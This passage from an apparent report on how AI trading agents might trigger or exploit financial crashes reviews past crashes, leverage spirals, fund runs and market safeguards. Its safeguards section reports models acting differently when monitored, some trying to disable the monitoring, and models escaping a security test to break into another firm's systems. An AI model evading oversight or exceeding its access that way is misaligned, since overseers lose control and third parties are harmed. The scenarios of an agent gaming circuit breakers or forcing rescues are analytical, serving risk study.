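The main 1987 crash lasted longer. Carlson (2006) describes in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* how it severely impaired the functioning of the markets. On 20 October, the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, promised to supply liquidity to the financial system, and the Fed privately encouraged banks to keep lending, according to Federal Reserve History. The Dow recovered more than half of its loss from Monday 19 October in two days, but took about two years to return to its earlier peak.

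Portfolio insurance is a better example of the weakness that a predicting agent might exploit than the 2010 sale is. Its formulas were not secret, and before the crash traders discussed the possibility that the selling might cause a meltdown. An agent that knew the formulas and how much money followed them could have estimated how much the insurers would sell after each fall.

### Quantitative funds in August 2007

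In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer had their worst losses ever. The funds were market-neutral: they bought some shares and shorted others so that moves in the whole market would have little effect on them. Many used similar models, so they had bought and shorted many of the same shares.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, proposed that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, possibly because of a margin call. Selling the shares it owned and buying back those it had shorted would have moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Suppose a fund with $100 million of its own money holds $400 million of shares and is short another $400 million. If the shares it holds fall by 2% and those it has shorted rise by 2%, the fund loses $16 million, or 16% of its money, even if the market as a whole hasn't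 moved. Its managers may then reduce their own positions, which pushes prices further in the same direction. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) traced the trouble to a brief wave of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. They also found signs that market makers temporarily withdrew money starting on 8 August. The funds' strategies rebounded strongly on 10 August, but funds that had already sold could not benefit. This sequence remains a hypothesis because Khandani and Lo inferred it from simulated strategies and market data, without seeing the funds' trading records.

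The episode's effects resemble those of predatory trading, but similar models and leverage are enough to explain them. A clever agent might have noticed that the funds' holdings overlapped. To exploit the overlap, it would also have needed to know which fund was close to selling.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a software mistake. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Customer orders sent to that server reactivated an old function, and the code that should have stopped it no longer worked properly. While handling 212 small customer orders, the server made more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

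Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unintended long positions and $3.15 billion in unintended short positions. Its trading moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight needed a rescue from outside investors within days.

This was the invented round trip described at the beginning, on a huge scale. Knight had plenty of power to move prices but no plan to profit from it, and its own shareholders bore most of the damage.

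### Bonds and sterling

US government bonds trade in one of the deepest markets in the world, but on 15 October 2014 their prices jumped for no clear reason. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year bonds, which moves in the opposite direction to their price, fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. A fall of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond by roughly 1.4%.

In a 2015 joint staff report on the episode, US authorities found that weak economic figures earlier that morning had contributed to heavy trading, but they could not identify a single cause for the 12-minute spike. Automated trading firms did more than half of the trading during the spike. They continued to offer prices but for smaller amounts, while many bank dealers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or withdrew for a time. The earlier estimate based on the square-root law was that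 moving a large government bond market by 1% might take trillions of dollars of orders. The price moved by more than 1% in this episode, and nobody has identified an order anywhere near that size.

The pound had a similar crash on 7 October 2016. Shortly after midnight in London, when few people were trading sterling, it fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes and then regained much of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements, which brings together the world's central banks, investigated and again found no single cause, but pointed to the time of day, option dealers who had to sell as the price fell, and stop-loss orders.

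It also found that a pause in trading may have made this crash worse. When CME paused its sterling futures, some firms that used the futures price as a guide stopped trading the currency itself. The same kind of pause seemed to help in 2010, when the trouble had started in the futures market.

### Crypto liquidations in October 2025

President Trump triggered the crash of 10 October 2025 by threatening an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply, and many traders held perpetual futures with high leverage. When the collateral for such a position runs too low, the crypto exchange's software closes it automatically, without waiting for the trader to answer a margin call.

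In the resulting fire sale, exchanges closed about $19 billion of leveraged positions in a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass, more than in any earlier crypto crash. Bitcoin fell from above $120,000 to about $105,000, and some smaller coins lost more than half their value within an hour. Prices partly recovered within days, but bitcoin was below $90,000 at times in November, so this was not a typical flash crash.

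The exchanges' rules also limited what a trader exploiting the crash could have earned. When losing traders' collateral could not cover what they owed, some exchanges closed winning positions early, a practice called automatic deleveraging. Some market makers had bet on a fall to offset the risk of coins they owned, and when exchanges closed those bets, the market makers were left exposed to falling prices. An agent that had bet correctly on the crash might also have had its position closed before prices reached the bottom.

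### Do fast traders usually calm extreme moves?

The largest crashes are too rare to show how high-frequency traders usually behave, so researchers have also studied thousands of smaller shocks. In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues examined the most extreme ten-second price movements in shares on Nasdaq. On average, high-frequency traders bought when others were selling heavily and sold when others were buying, which steadied prices. The study found little evidence that these traders had caused the movements.

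When several shares had extreme movements at the same time, however, high-frequency traders took more liquidity than they supplied. A plausible reason is that a firm can afford to lose money on one share but not on many at once. French data are less favourable to fast traders. During flash crashes on the Paris exchange, they took liquidity even when the exchange was rewarding them for providing it, and slower traders stepped in to buy at the lower prices.

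Van Kervel and Menkveld found in 2019 that fast traders at first trade against a large institutional order, which helps the institution, but later trade in the same direction if the order seems well informed. Ordinary programs already do a mild version of what Hall's "Flo" does.

Kirilenko and colleagues measured anticipation over an even shorter period. From 3 to 5 May 2010, fast traders placed about 34% of the E-mini sell orders that traded immediately. Their share was 55% just before the highest price offered by buyers fell, and 15% just after. One second after these traders bought, the price was higher by about 17% of the smallest possible price step, or about $2 on a contract worth roughly $55,000. These firms could predict the market well enough to earn tiny amounts many times over, but nothing in this evidence suggests that they could foresee the crash.

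### AI traders in 2026

As of December 2026, no investigation has established that AI traders caused a market crash that year. In the nearest case, more than 1,500 agents rushed into one memecoin on 1 March, but the market was small and the agents were buying. US shares fell in February after an essay about AI was published, but there is no evidence that AI agents were responsible for the selling.

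A small crash could have escaped notice, because public trading data don't show what kind of program placed an order. A large one would probably lead regulators to demand firms' records, as they did after the 2010 flash crash, but the authorities still took almost five years to charge Sarao.

### If someone had planned it

Suppose an agent had caused the 2010 crash on purpose by selling the same 35,000 contracts before the pause. To profit from the E-mini alone, it would have had to buy them back before the price recovered. But longer-term investors sold only about 30,000 more contracts than they bought during the fall, so buying 35,000 near the bottom would probably have ended the crash and raised the price the agent had to pay. It would have needed other people's forced selling to continue while it bought, or a bet in another market, such as options.

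An agent could have made money more easily by waiting for someone else's crash. Each E-mini contract was worth $50 per index point, and the lowest price was 1,056. Someone who bought 1,000 contracts at that price and sold them 5% higher would have made about $2.6 million in a few minutes. The purchase would also have helped steady the price.

A deliberate trader would have a large advantage over the programs in these crashes because it could choose when to act. Waddell & Reed sold because it was worried about Europe, portfolio insurers sold according to formulas, and Knight traded by accident. A superintelligent agent could watch for a day when offers to buy were disappearing, many borrowers were close to a margin call and most market makers were near their limits. It could also learn from failed attempts and change its method, as Sarao did on a much smaller scale. None of these crashes involved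 such an agent, or the defences that other traders might develop after encountering one.

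## Could the damage spread to the wider economy?

Most of the fast crashes described so far reversed within hours or days and did little harm to the economy. A price swing becomes a systemic disruption when it causes major institutions to fail, lenders to turn away sound borrowers, or the economy to produce less.

The size of a market fall is a poor guide to whether it will damage the wider economy. US technology shares lost about $5 trillion between March 2000 and October 2002, but the recession of 2001 was mild. In April 2008 the International Monetary Fund put the potential losses from the US mortgage crisis at about $945 billion. In the recession that came with that crisis, US output fell by about 4% and unemployment rose to 10%.

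The main difference was who took the losses. Savers owned most of the technology shares outright, while banks and other heavily indebted firms held much of the mortgage debt. Suppose a bank keeps £5 of its own money for every £100 it lends. If it loses £1 on trading and can't raise more money, it has to cut its lending by £20 to restore that ratio. A trading agent that bankrupted a few hedge funds would therefore do little damage to the economy unless the losses reached banks, insurers or pension funds.

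### How a leverage spiral works

Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own money and $90 million of loans, and its lenders won't let it hold assets worth more than ten times its own money. If its $100 million of assets fall in value by 2%, it has $98 million of assets but only $8 million of its own money, so it can hold at most $80 million of assets. It has to sell $18 million of them, nine times what it lost.

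What happens next depends on how far those sales push the price down. The table compares a market where selling $18 million lowers the price by 1% with one where it lowers the price by 3%. For simplicity, each sale goes through before the price falls.

| Round | Forced sale in the deeper market | Forced sale in the thinner market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18.0 million | $18.0 million |
| 2 | $7.2 million | $21.6 million |
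| 3 | $2.6 million | $18.1 million |
| 4 | $0.9 million | $9.8 million |

In the deeper market the spiral soon fades. The price ends less than 4% below its starting point, and the fund has $6.8 million left. In the thinner market the second sale is larger than the first. After four rounds the price is down by about 13%, and the fund has $2.1 million left.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) gives a general formula for spirals like these. If every 1% fall forces enough selling to cause a further fall of *κ*%, the total fall is the original one divided by 1 − *κ*. The total is twice the original fall if *κ* is 0.5 and 20 times if it is 0.95. The formula assumes that each extra sale moves the price as much as the last. Under the square-root law, each extra sale moves the price less, which usually stopped spirals from getting out of control in Kohli's simulations.

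Lenders can make matters worse. In *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009), Brunnermeier and Pedersen described two connected spirals. The table shows a loss spiral, in which falling prices use up a trader's own money. In a margin spiral, volatile prices also lead lenders to require traders to put up more of their own money. If the fund's lenders had cut its limit from ten times its own money to five after the first loss, it would have had to sell $58 million of assets, not $18 million. Lenders may tighten their terms because they can't tell whether a price fell because of bad news or because somebody had to sell. Market makers borrow too, so the same demands can force them to trade less just when sellers need them most.

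### Two rescues

The hedge fund LTCM began 1998 with about $4.8 billion of capital. It had bet heavily that price gaps between similar bonds would narrow. In August Russia defaulted on part of its debt, investors rushed into the safest and most easily traded bonds, and the gaps widened. By the end of the month LTCM had $2.3 billion left to support more than $125 billion of assets, according to the US President's Working Group on Financial Markets. It also had derivatives contracts with a face value of more than $1 trillion.

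If LTCM had defaulted, its trading partners would have seized its collateral and tried to sell it at the same time, in markets that were already short of buyers. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest partners could have lost a total of $3 billion to $5 billion. Large banks could probably have survived losses of that size, so the main argument for a rescue was the harm a sudden mass sale might have done to everyone else. On 23 September, after talks at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve lent LTCM nothing, but it cut interest rates three times that autumn. The US economy kept growing.

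Britain's crisis of 2022 began in government bonds, known as gilts, which are one of the safest kinds of investment. Many pension funds had borrowed to buy extra gilts so that their assets would rise and fall in line with the value of the pensions they had promised. On 23 September the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and gilt prices fell sharply. A long-dated gilt can lose about 20% of its value when its yield rises by one percentage point. A fund holding £3 of such gilts for every £1 of its own money would then lose about 60% of that money.

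The funds sold gilts to meet demands for collateral, which lowered prices further. Based on fund managers' reports, the Bank of England expected forced sales of at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts, in a market where about £12 billion was traded each day. On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion a day, and the yield on 30-year gilts fell by about one percentage point within hours. The Bank bought only £19.3 billion in total and later sold the bonds at a profit.

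Most of the pension schemes were solvent, because higher yields had reduced the present value of the pensions they owed, but they couldn't turn other assets into cash quickly enough. The trouble still reached households that week, when mortgage lenders withdrew hundreds of deals. Lenders would have withdrawn some of these anyway, because markets expected higher interest rates.

Public news caused the first losses in both crises, and leverage forced many holders of similar assets to sell together. Nobody had to manipulate a market to start either one. A superintelligent trader would have had trouble seeing LTCM's positions because the fund was secretive, but the pension funds' strategy was well known, and the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had examined its risks in 2018.

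### Less time to respond

LTCM's rescuers had about three weeks to act after the fund told investors of its losses, and the Bank of England had five days after the tax announcement. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue that AI could shorten such crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours.

In their account, a financial institution that suffers a shock must choose whether to run or stay. If a crisis is coming, the first to sell get the best prices and the last may go bankrupt. If it isn't, those who stay avoid selling cheaply. Suppose an institution can now sell an asset for £95 that was worth £100 before the shock. Waiting will leave it with £102 if the others stay but only £70 if they run. Selling is better on average once the chance that the others will run exceeds about 22%, since 0.78 × £102 + 0.22 × £70 is about £95. An institution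 can therefore have good reason to run even when it thinks the others will probably stay.

AI systems with similar data would tend to reach this decision at about the same time. If they all decide to stay, they may buy what others are selling and calm the market sooner than people would. If they decide to run, the authorities may have no chance to gather 14 banks for a meeting. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that crises would become faster and more severe, and that how likely they were would depend partly on how well the authorities used AI.

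This argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured how much AI would speed up a banking crisis. The crypto crash of October 2025 showed that automatic selling can happen very quickly. In that crash, the exchanges' software followed fixed rules, so a crisis could happen this way without a highly intelligent AI.

### Many agents with the same opinion

One trader's mistakes usually matter little because another's opposite mistakes cancel them out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether mistakes would still cancel out if the traders were language models. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios, removed the part of each response that the gap between price and value could explain, and measured how strongly the remaining parts moved together.

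For *N* agents whose leftover behaviour has variance *σ*² and average correlation *ρ*, the variance of the group's average is:

(1 − *ρ*) × *σ*² ÷ *N* + *ρ* × *σ*²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. With 100 independent agents, only 1% of a single agent's variance would remain. With a correlation of 0.5, which is close to what Ross and colleagues found, 50.5% would remain. The correlation was higher between more capable models and did not clearly depend on whether the same company had made both. But the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The most capable of these models was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is far from superintelligent.

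Agreement among language models can help a market as well as harm it. Ross and colleagues built a simulated market in which an asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The more noise traders they replaced with language models, the closer the price stayed to the true value. They then gave every model eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of only language models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level in a market of only noise traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

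The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, and real news is rarely so unanimous. Still, the result suggests that if an agent could plant a false story in a source that many trading models use, their trades might move the market at little cost to the agent.

Kohli examined what would happen if millions of people let AI advisers manage their savings. The simulation used the real returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022. Each client's adviser formed a view, adjusted the portfolio and ran a daily risk check. Half the advisers reduced their holdings when prices became volatile, and 30% halved their holdings after a loss of more than 15%.

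At current levels of concentration, with one company accounting for about 80% of chatbot use, the advisers' opinions varied together as if there were only two independent investors. This isn't separate evidence of similarity between models, because Kohli took that figure from Ross and colleagues. More surprisingly, concentration did not make market-wide selling worse. The advisers' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, while their automatic risk checks made them sell everything at once. Spreading clients across more AI companies had almost no effect on extreme selling, but varying the risk rules, slowing down sales and limiting how much the advisers could trade together reduced it by 63%.

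Kohli also replayed past crises with AI advisers holding 10% of the market:

| Crisis | Largest fall without the advisers | Change caused by the advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, around LTCM's near-collapse | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper |
| 2008 financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower |
| 2020 pandemic crash | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper |

In the simulation, the advisers did the most harm in the fast crash of 2020. In 2008 they sold early and bought back before the market reached its lowest point. They had little effect on ordinary days. Even with 15% of the market, they raised its annual volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%. These results depend heavily on the assumed risk rules. The advisers also use no leverage, so the simulation measures how far the market would fall but not whether banks would fail.

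Other models suggest that some risks can appear only when agents act together. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulated firms that trained agents on similar data towards similar goals. The risk of joint losses rose from 39.2% in calm conditions to 79.3% under stress, although the agents' positions were about as similar in both. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) shows mathematically that agents can each pass a test alone and still be dangerous as a group if they respond to the same events.

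Evidence from real funds is much less clear. *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compared 601 US funds whose advisers said they used AI in investment decisions with 1,422 funds whose advisers did not mention it. Returns in the AI group did not move together more closely than returns in the other group. During market stress in March 2020, August 2024 and April 2025, funds in the AI group sold the same shares slightly more often, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Advisers may also use AI without saying so, or say they use it when it hardly affects their trades. When Meng and Chen had another language model classify the advisers, its labels often differed from the original ones. The study therefore neither confirms the danger nor rules it out.

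### Runs on funds

Many investment funds let people withdraw money on short notice while holding assets that are expensive to sell quickly. Investors who withdraw first get the full price, while the cost of selling the assets falls on those who stay. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues used AI investors to test how this could lead to a run.

Their fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can decide whether to leave early. Anyone who leaves receives 1, but paying it uses up 1.25 of the fund's assets. The remaining assets earn a return that depends on the strength of the fund's investments, and the investors who stay divide the total. If that strength is 0.6, each investor gets 1.2 when everyone stays. But if the other 29 all leave, the last of the 30 gets only 0.79 by staying.

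| Strength of investments | Payment if everyone stays | Others who must leave before it pays to follow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1.04 | 7 of 29 |
| 0.55 | 1.10 | 14 of 29 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 21 of 29 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 27 of 29 |

Everyone should leave if the strength is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.77. Between those levels, the right choice depends on what the others do.

The Q-learning investors all left when the strength was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. They chose much worse when the researchers added a risk of default. In this version, a strength of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the fund earns a high return and a 20% chance that those who stay get nothing. Staying is still the better choice on average, but nearly all the Q-learning investors learned to leave.

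The cause resembles the "artificial stupidity" in the collusion experiments. At a strength of 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays. Each default lowers a program's estimate of that value by a tenth, so five in a row reduce it to 0.94, less than the guaranteed 1 from leaving. The chance that any given five rounds all end in default is only 1 in 3,125, but each program trained for 500,000 rounds, so such a run was likely at some point. Once a program had learned to leave, it rarely tried staying again. A similar error made the programs in the collusion experiments richer, but here it trapped them in what *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) calls a "lose-lose" outcome.

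Investors that used the language model DeepSeek R1 calculated the odds correctly, and the risk of default hardly changed their choices. But when the right choice depended on what the others did, they made different choices, even though they were copies of the same model with the same instructions. Some stayed because they expected the others to stay, while some left to guard against the worst outcome. Giving each copy a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength made their reasoning more alike, and their choices then closely matched the theory.

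A superintelligent investor would presumably avoid the Q-learning programs' mistake. But intelligence alone would not remove the danger of a run, because leaving is the right choice if enough others leave. An agent that had bet against the fund's assets could exploit this. If the fund's strength were 0.52, the agent would need to frighten only seven of the other 29 investors before the rest had good reason to follow. At 0.7 it would need to frighten 27, so even a very persuasive agent would do better to look for weak funds.

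### Prices that people can't read

The risks described so far come from traders selling too much at once. Brunnermeier describes a slower danger, in which some traders understand so much more than others that the others can no longer tell what prices mean and trade less.

When a company's share price falls, traders ask what the sellers might know. They can learn something from the price because they have a rough idea of how people turn information into trades. If machines whose reasoning nobody understood set most prices, a fall might reflect bad news, a trap for other traders or an error. People would be reluctant to buy after a fall because they wouldn't know whether the price was too low or about to drop further. With fewer willing buyers, the next shock would move prices more, which would give people another reason to stay away.

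This could hurt the economy even without a crash. Investors want a higher return on shares and bonds that they might struggle to sell. If a company has to offer investors 8% a year instead of 7%, it will no longer build a £100 million factory that earns £7.5 million a year.

People might not withdraw so readily. Individual investors in Taiwan kept trading through years of heavy losses, and the Medallion fund has used secret methods for decades without scaring everyone else out of the market. Most savers also buy an index fund and rely on others to read prices. Brunnermeier thinks relying on prices in this way would become less attractive, but he expects AI's benefits to finance to outweigh the risks.

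### Setting a trap for a central bank

Central banks find it hard to refuse a rescue when the alternative may be a crisis, and traders know this. A rescue can turn a bad bet into a good one. Suppose a trade gains £2 million in 95% of cases and loses £50 million in the other 5%. On average it loses £600,000. If traders can rely on a central bank to step in before the loss exceeds £10 million, the same trade makes £1.4 million on average.

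People have long exploited this. Brunnermeier worries that AI agents could arrange their positions to make a rescue unavoidable, and that officials would recognise what they had done only afterwards. He compares the strategy to AlphaGo's move 37, a Go move whose strength experts saw only later. The agents might benefit even without a crisis, because a central bank might raise interest rates by less than it should if a larger rise would make enough leveraged funds fail. Brunnermeier calls this financial dominance.

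A mild, unplanned version occurred in 2022. The Bank of England was trying to bring down inflation and was about to start selling gilts from its holdings, but it had to buy gilts instead and delay the sales by four weeks. An agent that had foreseen the rescue and bought 30-year gilts the day before could have made well over 10% in a day.

That agent's buying would also have supported the price when pension funds needed buyers. To do harm, it would have had to sell enough to make the rescue necessary, then switch to buying just before the announcement. It would also have needed to know what kind of rescue was coming. LTCM's rescue left its original investors with only a tenth of what remained of the fund, so a trader who had expected the rescue to protect them would have lost heavily. Nobody has shown that an AI system can do this, and Brunnermeier offers it as a scenario to prepare for.

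### Reasons the damage might stay contained

A trader rich enough to bring down a financial system would probably own much of what a collapse would destroy. If an agent holds $500 billion of shares and has bet $100 billion on a fall, a 30% crash earns it $30 billion on the bet and loses it $150 billion on the shares. Even an agent that had bet more on a fall than it owned would need someone able to pay its winnings. In September 2008 the insurer AIG could not pay what it owed to banks that had bought protection against mortgage losses. Those banks got their money because the US government rescued AIG.

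A collapse could also end the agent's profitable trading business. If the agent makes $5 billion a year from ordinary trading, and its owner discounts future profits at 5% a year, that business is worth $100 billion. The owner would be foolish to risk it for a smaller gain from a crash.

This is a strong argument against deliberately causing a total collapse, but a weaker one against smaller crises, which an agent like Hall's "Flo" could survive and profit from repeatedly. It also holds only if the agent's goal includes its owner's other wealth and future profits, which a badly designed reward might leave out. Having money at stake also gives little protection against accidents. LTCM's partners had most of their own fortunes in the fund and still came close to ruin.

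Rival traders provide a second defence. When a price falls too far, anyone who recognises this can profit by buying, and the accurately informed models in Ross and colleagues' market did so. Several capable rivals should make it harder for one agent to keep prices wrong for long. This defence works best before a crisis, because rivals also lose borrowed money in a margin spiral. During the gilt crisis, many investors probably thought long-dated gilts were cheap, but too few had the cash to buy them.

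A central bank can create its own currency and wait for prices to recover, so its promise to buy can be enough to stop a fall in prices. The Bank of England used less than a third of the £65 billion it had offered. Even a very rich agent that bet against such a promise would be trading against a buyer that could not run out of money. But a central bank can't create foreign currency, and its purchases don't make a bankrupt firm solvent. It may also hesitate to buy when inflation is high. To help in a crisis that lasted minutes, it would need lending or buying arrangements already in place, as Danielsson and Uthemann recommend.

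AI investors may also be less prone to panic than people. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, repeated classic experiments on herding with language models in place of people. Each participant gets a private clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier participants did. Someone whose clue is bad may still buy because others have bought. The models relied mainly on their own clues and made more rational decisions than people had. Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI advice could therefore lead to fewer bubbles.

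However, Hansen and Lee could get the models to herd by telling them to maximise profit when following the crowd was the profitable choice. A trading firm would probably give the same instruction. The models had also picked up some human biases. More importantly, traders can act alike without copying one another. If a thousand agents read the same false report and each independently decides to sell, the price falls even though none of them is herding in the sense that Hansen and Lee tested.

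### What superintelligence would add

Leverage spirals and runs on funds happened long before AI, and wide use of fairly simple systems could speed them up. In Kohli's simulation, the harm came from risk rules that a person could write in a few lines. The Q-learning investors rushed to withdraw their money because they had learned badly. For these dangers, the number of similar systems and the amount of borrowed money matter more than how capable any one system is.

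Brunnermeier's scenarios depend much more on intelligence. Prices become unreadable in his sense only if people remain unable to follow the machines' reasoning for a long time, and a central bank can fall into a trap only if the agents understand it much better than it understands them. These scenarios also have less evidence behind them, because no existing system has that advantage over a whole market or a central bank.

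A superintelligent agent could also exploit the ordinary weaknesses by working out which funds were close to their borrowing limits, which investors would leave if a few others did, and which news source most trading models relied on. Kohli tested how much damage an error in one company's AI could do. A burst of false pessimism lowered the market by 1.05% at worst when the company served 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it served 10%. In a market full of similar, indebted traders, an exceptional agent would therefore have far more power than its own money would give it.

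## Would existing safeguards hold?

An agent that tried any of these schemes would have to get its orders past brokers, lenders, exchanges and regulators. Their controls handle mistakes and sudden price jumps fairly well, but are much less effective against a patient trader who knows the rules.

### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

Since the flash crash of 2010, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 has required US brokers with direct access to an exchange to check every order automatically before sending it. Their software must reject any order that would take a customer past a preset credit limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, which paid a $12 million penalty over its 45-minute accident. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to any software that could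 stop the orders.

A check also fails if people can click past it. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible, and the trader could dismiss them all at once. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let the other $189 billion through to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Swedish shares briefly fell by about 8%. UK regulators fined Citigroup almost £62 million.

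European Union rules on algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018, add duties for the trading firm itself. The firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, monitor it with alerts that arrive within five seconds, and have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all the firm's outstanding orders.

Such checks could well stop an agent from crashing a market through a software fault or one enormous order, but they would do little against a scheme made up of ordinary orders. In the earlier example, where an agent bought 100,000 shares in small pieces and sold them to trend followers, every order would pass because the broker checks whether customers can afford their orders, not why they placed them.

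Testing may also be less reassuring for advanced AI than for older programs. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which some models behaved differently when they saw signs of being monitored, and a few tried to disable the monitoring. The researchers had designed those situations to provoke such behaviour, so the results don't show how common it is in normal use. But if a model can recognise a test, passing is weaker evidence of how it will trade afterwards. Tests also don't always contain a model. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had escaped onto the open internet during a security evaluation and broken into part of another AI company's systems while looking for the test answers.

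### Limits on size and borrowing

A position limit caps how much of a contract one trader can hold. In the United States, federal limits mainly cover commodities such as wheat, oil and gold. Shares have no comparable general cap, although an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company must disclose the stake within days.

Margin, the collateral that lenders and exchanges demand, limits traders in most other markets. It works poorly when each lender sees only part of a trader's borrowing. The US investment firm Archegos used contracts with several banks to bet on the shares of a few companies, and by March 2021 it had about $160 billion of positions and $36 billion of its own money. None of the banks knew the total. When some of the shares fell, margin calls led to a fire sale that cost the banks more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse. In 2024 a jury convicted the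 founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud and market manipulation. Prosecutors said his buying had pushed up the prices of the shares he held.

Margin calls ended the scheme, but only after it had grown large enough to hurt major banks. An agent could copy the method by spreading its positions across lenders and countries. Stricter margin requirements would limit how far it could do this, but they would also make borrowing more expensive for everyone, including the market makers whose offers keep prices steady.

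### Trading halts

After the 2010 crash, US regulators introduced price bands for individual shares. Shares in most large companies cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. These bands would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture.

The bands limit only how fast a price moves, so a share that falls by 1% every five minutes loses 11% in an hour without coming near its band. Many pauses at once can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. With some shares paused, traders struggled to value the funds that held them, and some funds briefly sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

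Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all shares when an index falls too far below the previous day's close. China introduced its own version in January 2016, with thresholds much closer together than the American ones.

| | First halt | Second halt | Third halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7% fall, 15 minutes | 13% fall, 15 minutes | 20% fall, rest of the day |
| China, January 2016 | 5% fall, 15 minutes | 7% fall, rest of the day | |

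The current American thresholds had their first real test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, when the S&P 500 reached the first threshold on four days.

| Date | Time of halt in New York | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. The index never reached the second threshold, but on three of the four days it closed below the level at which trading had halted, and nobody can know what it would have done without the halts. They gave people time to think during a real economic shock, but the decline continued until 23 March, when the Federal Reserve announced a much larger rescue programme.

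China's circuit-breaker rule lasted four trading days. On Monday 4 January the CSI 300 index fell by 5% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Within minutes of reopening, the fall reached 7% and the market closed for the day. On Thursday the same sequence closed the market before 10 a.m., after less than 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that night. It said that circuit breakers had not been the main cause of the falls but had made them worse through a magnet effect, in which people hurry to trade before a halt and so push prices towards it.

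Suppose a Chinese investor's shares were worth 100 yuan yesterday and are worth 94 now, and the market is near its final threshold. If the market closes, she expects to get 90 tomorrow. If it doesn't, she expects the price to recover to 96. She is better off selling now if she thinks the chance of a closure is above one third. Her sale also pushes the index closer to the threshold, which gives the next investor more reason to sell.

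The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this effect in a 1994 model, and Hui Chen and colleagues found it again with a more recent model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. China's experience fits the models, but investors had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was weakening, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The design also mattered, because after the first halt a further fall of only two percentage points would close the Chinese market for the day. The US market would have to fall another six points to reach even its second 15-minute pause.

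### How an agent could use a halt

Brunnermeier agrees that circuit breakers have helped to contain flash crashes, but objects that a clever trader can target a published threshold. An agent could strengthen the magnet effect, trigger a halt to stop its rivals from trading, or take positions that will gain when the market reopens.

The square-root law gives a rough estimate of how much less trading this takes than causing a crash. On a day when the market's volatility is 4%, pushing an index down by 7% from the previous close would take about three days' worth of trading volume. If bad news has already pushed it down by 6.8%, the last 0.2 percentage points would take only 0.25% of a day's volume, or about 1,200 times less. Researchers have not tested the law in such conditions, and the agent would still need a bet that paid off after the halt. US rules also allow the 7% halt only once a day,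 and not in the last 35 minutes of trading.

Halts also don't cover every market. Currencies and government bonds trade largely between banks, funds and specialised firms, with no single mechanism to stop all of that trading, and crypto exchanges run around the clock. Pausing one market can worsen disruption in another that depends on its prices, as happened when sterling crashed in 2016. Longer or more frequent halts would also prevent people who urgently need to sell from doing so.

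### The problem of intent

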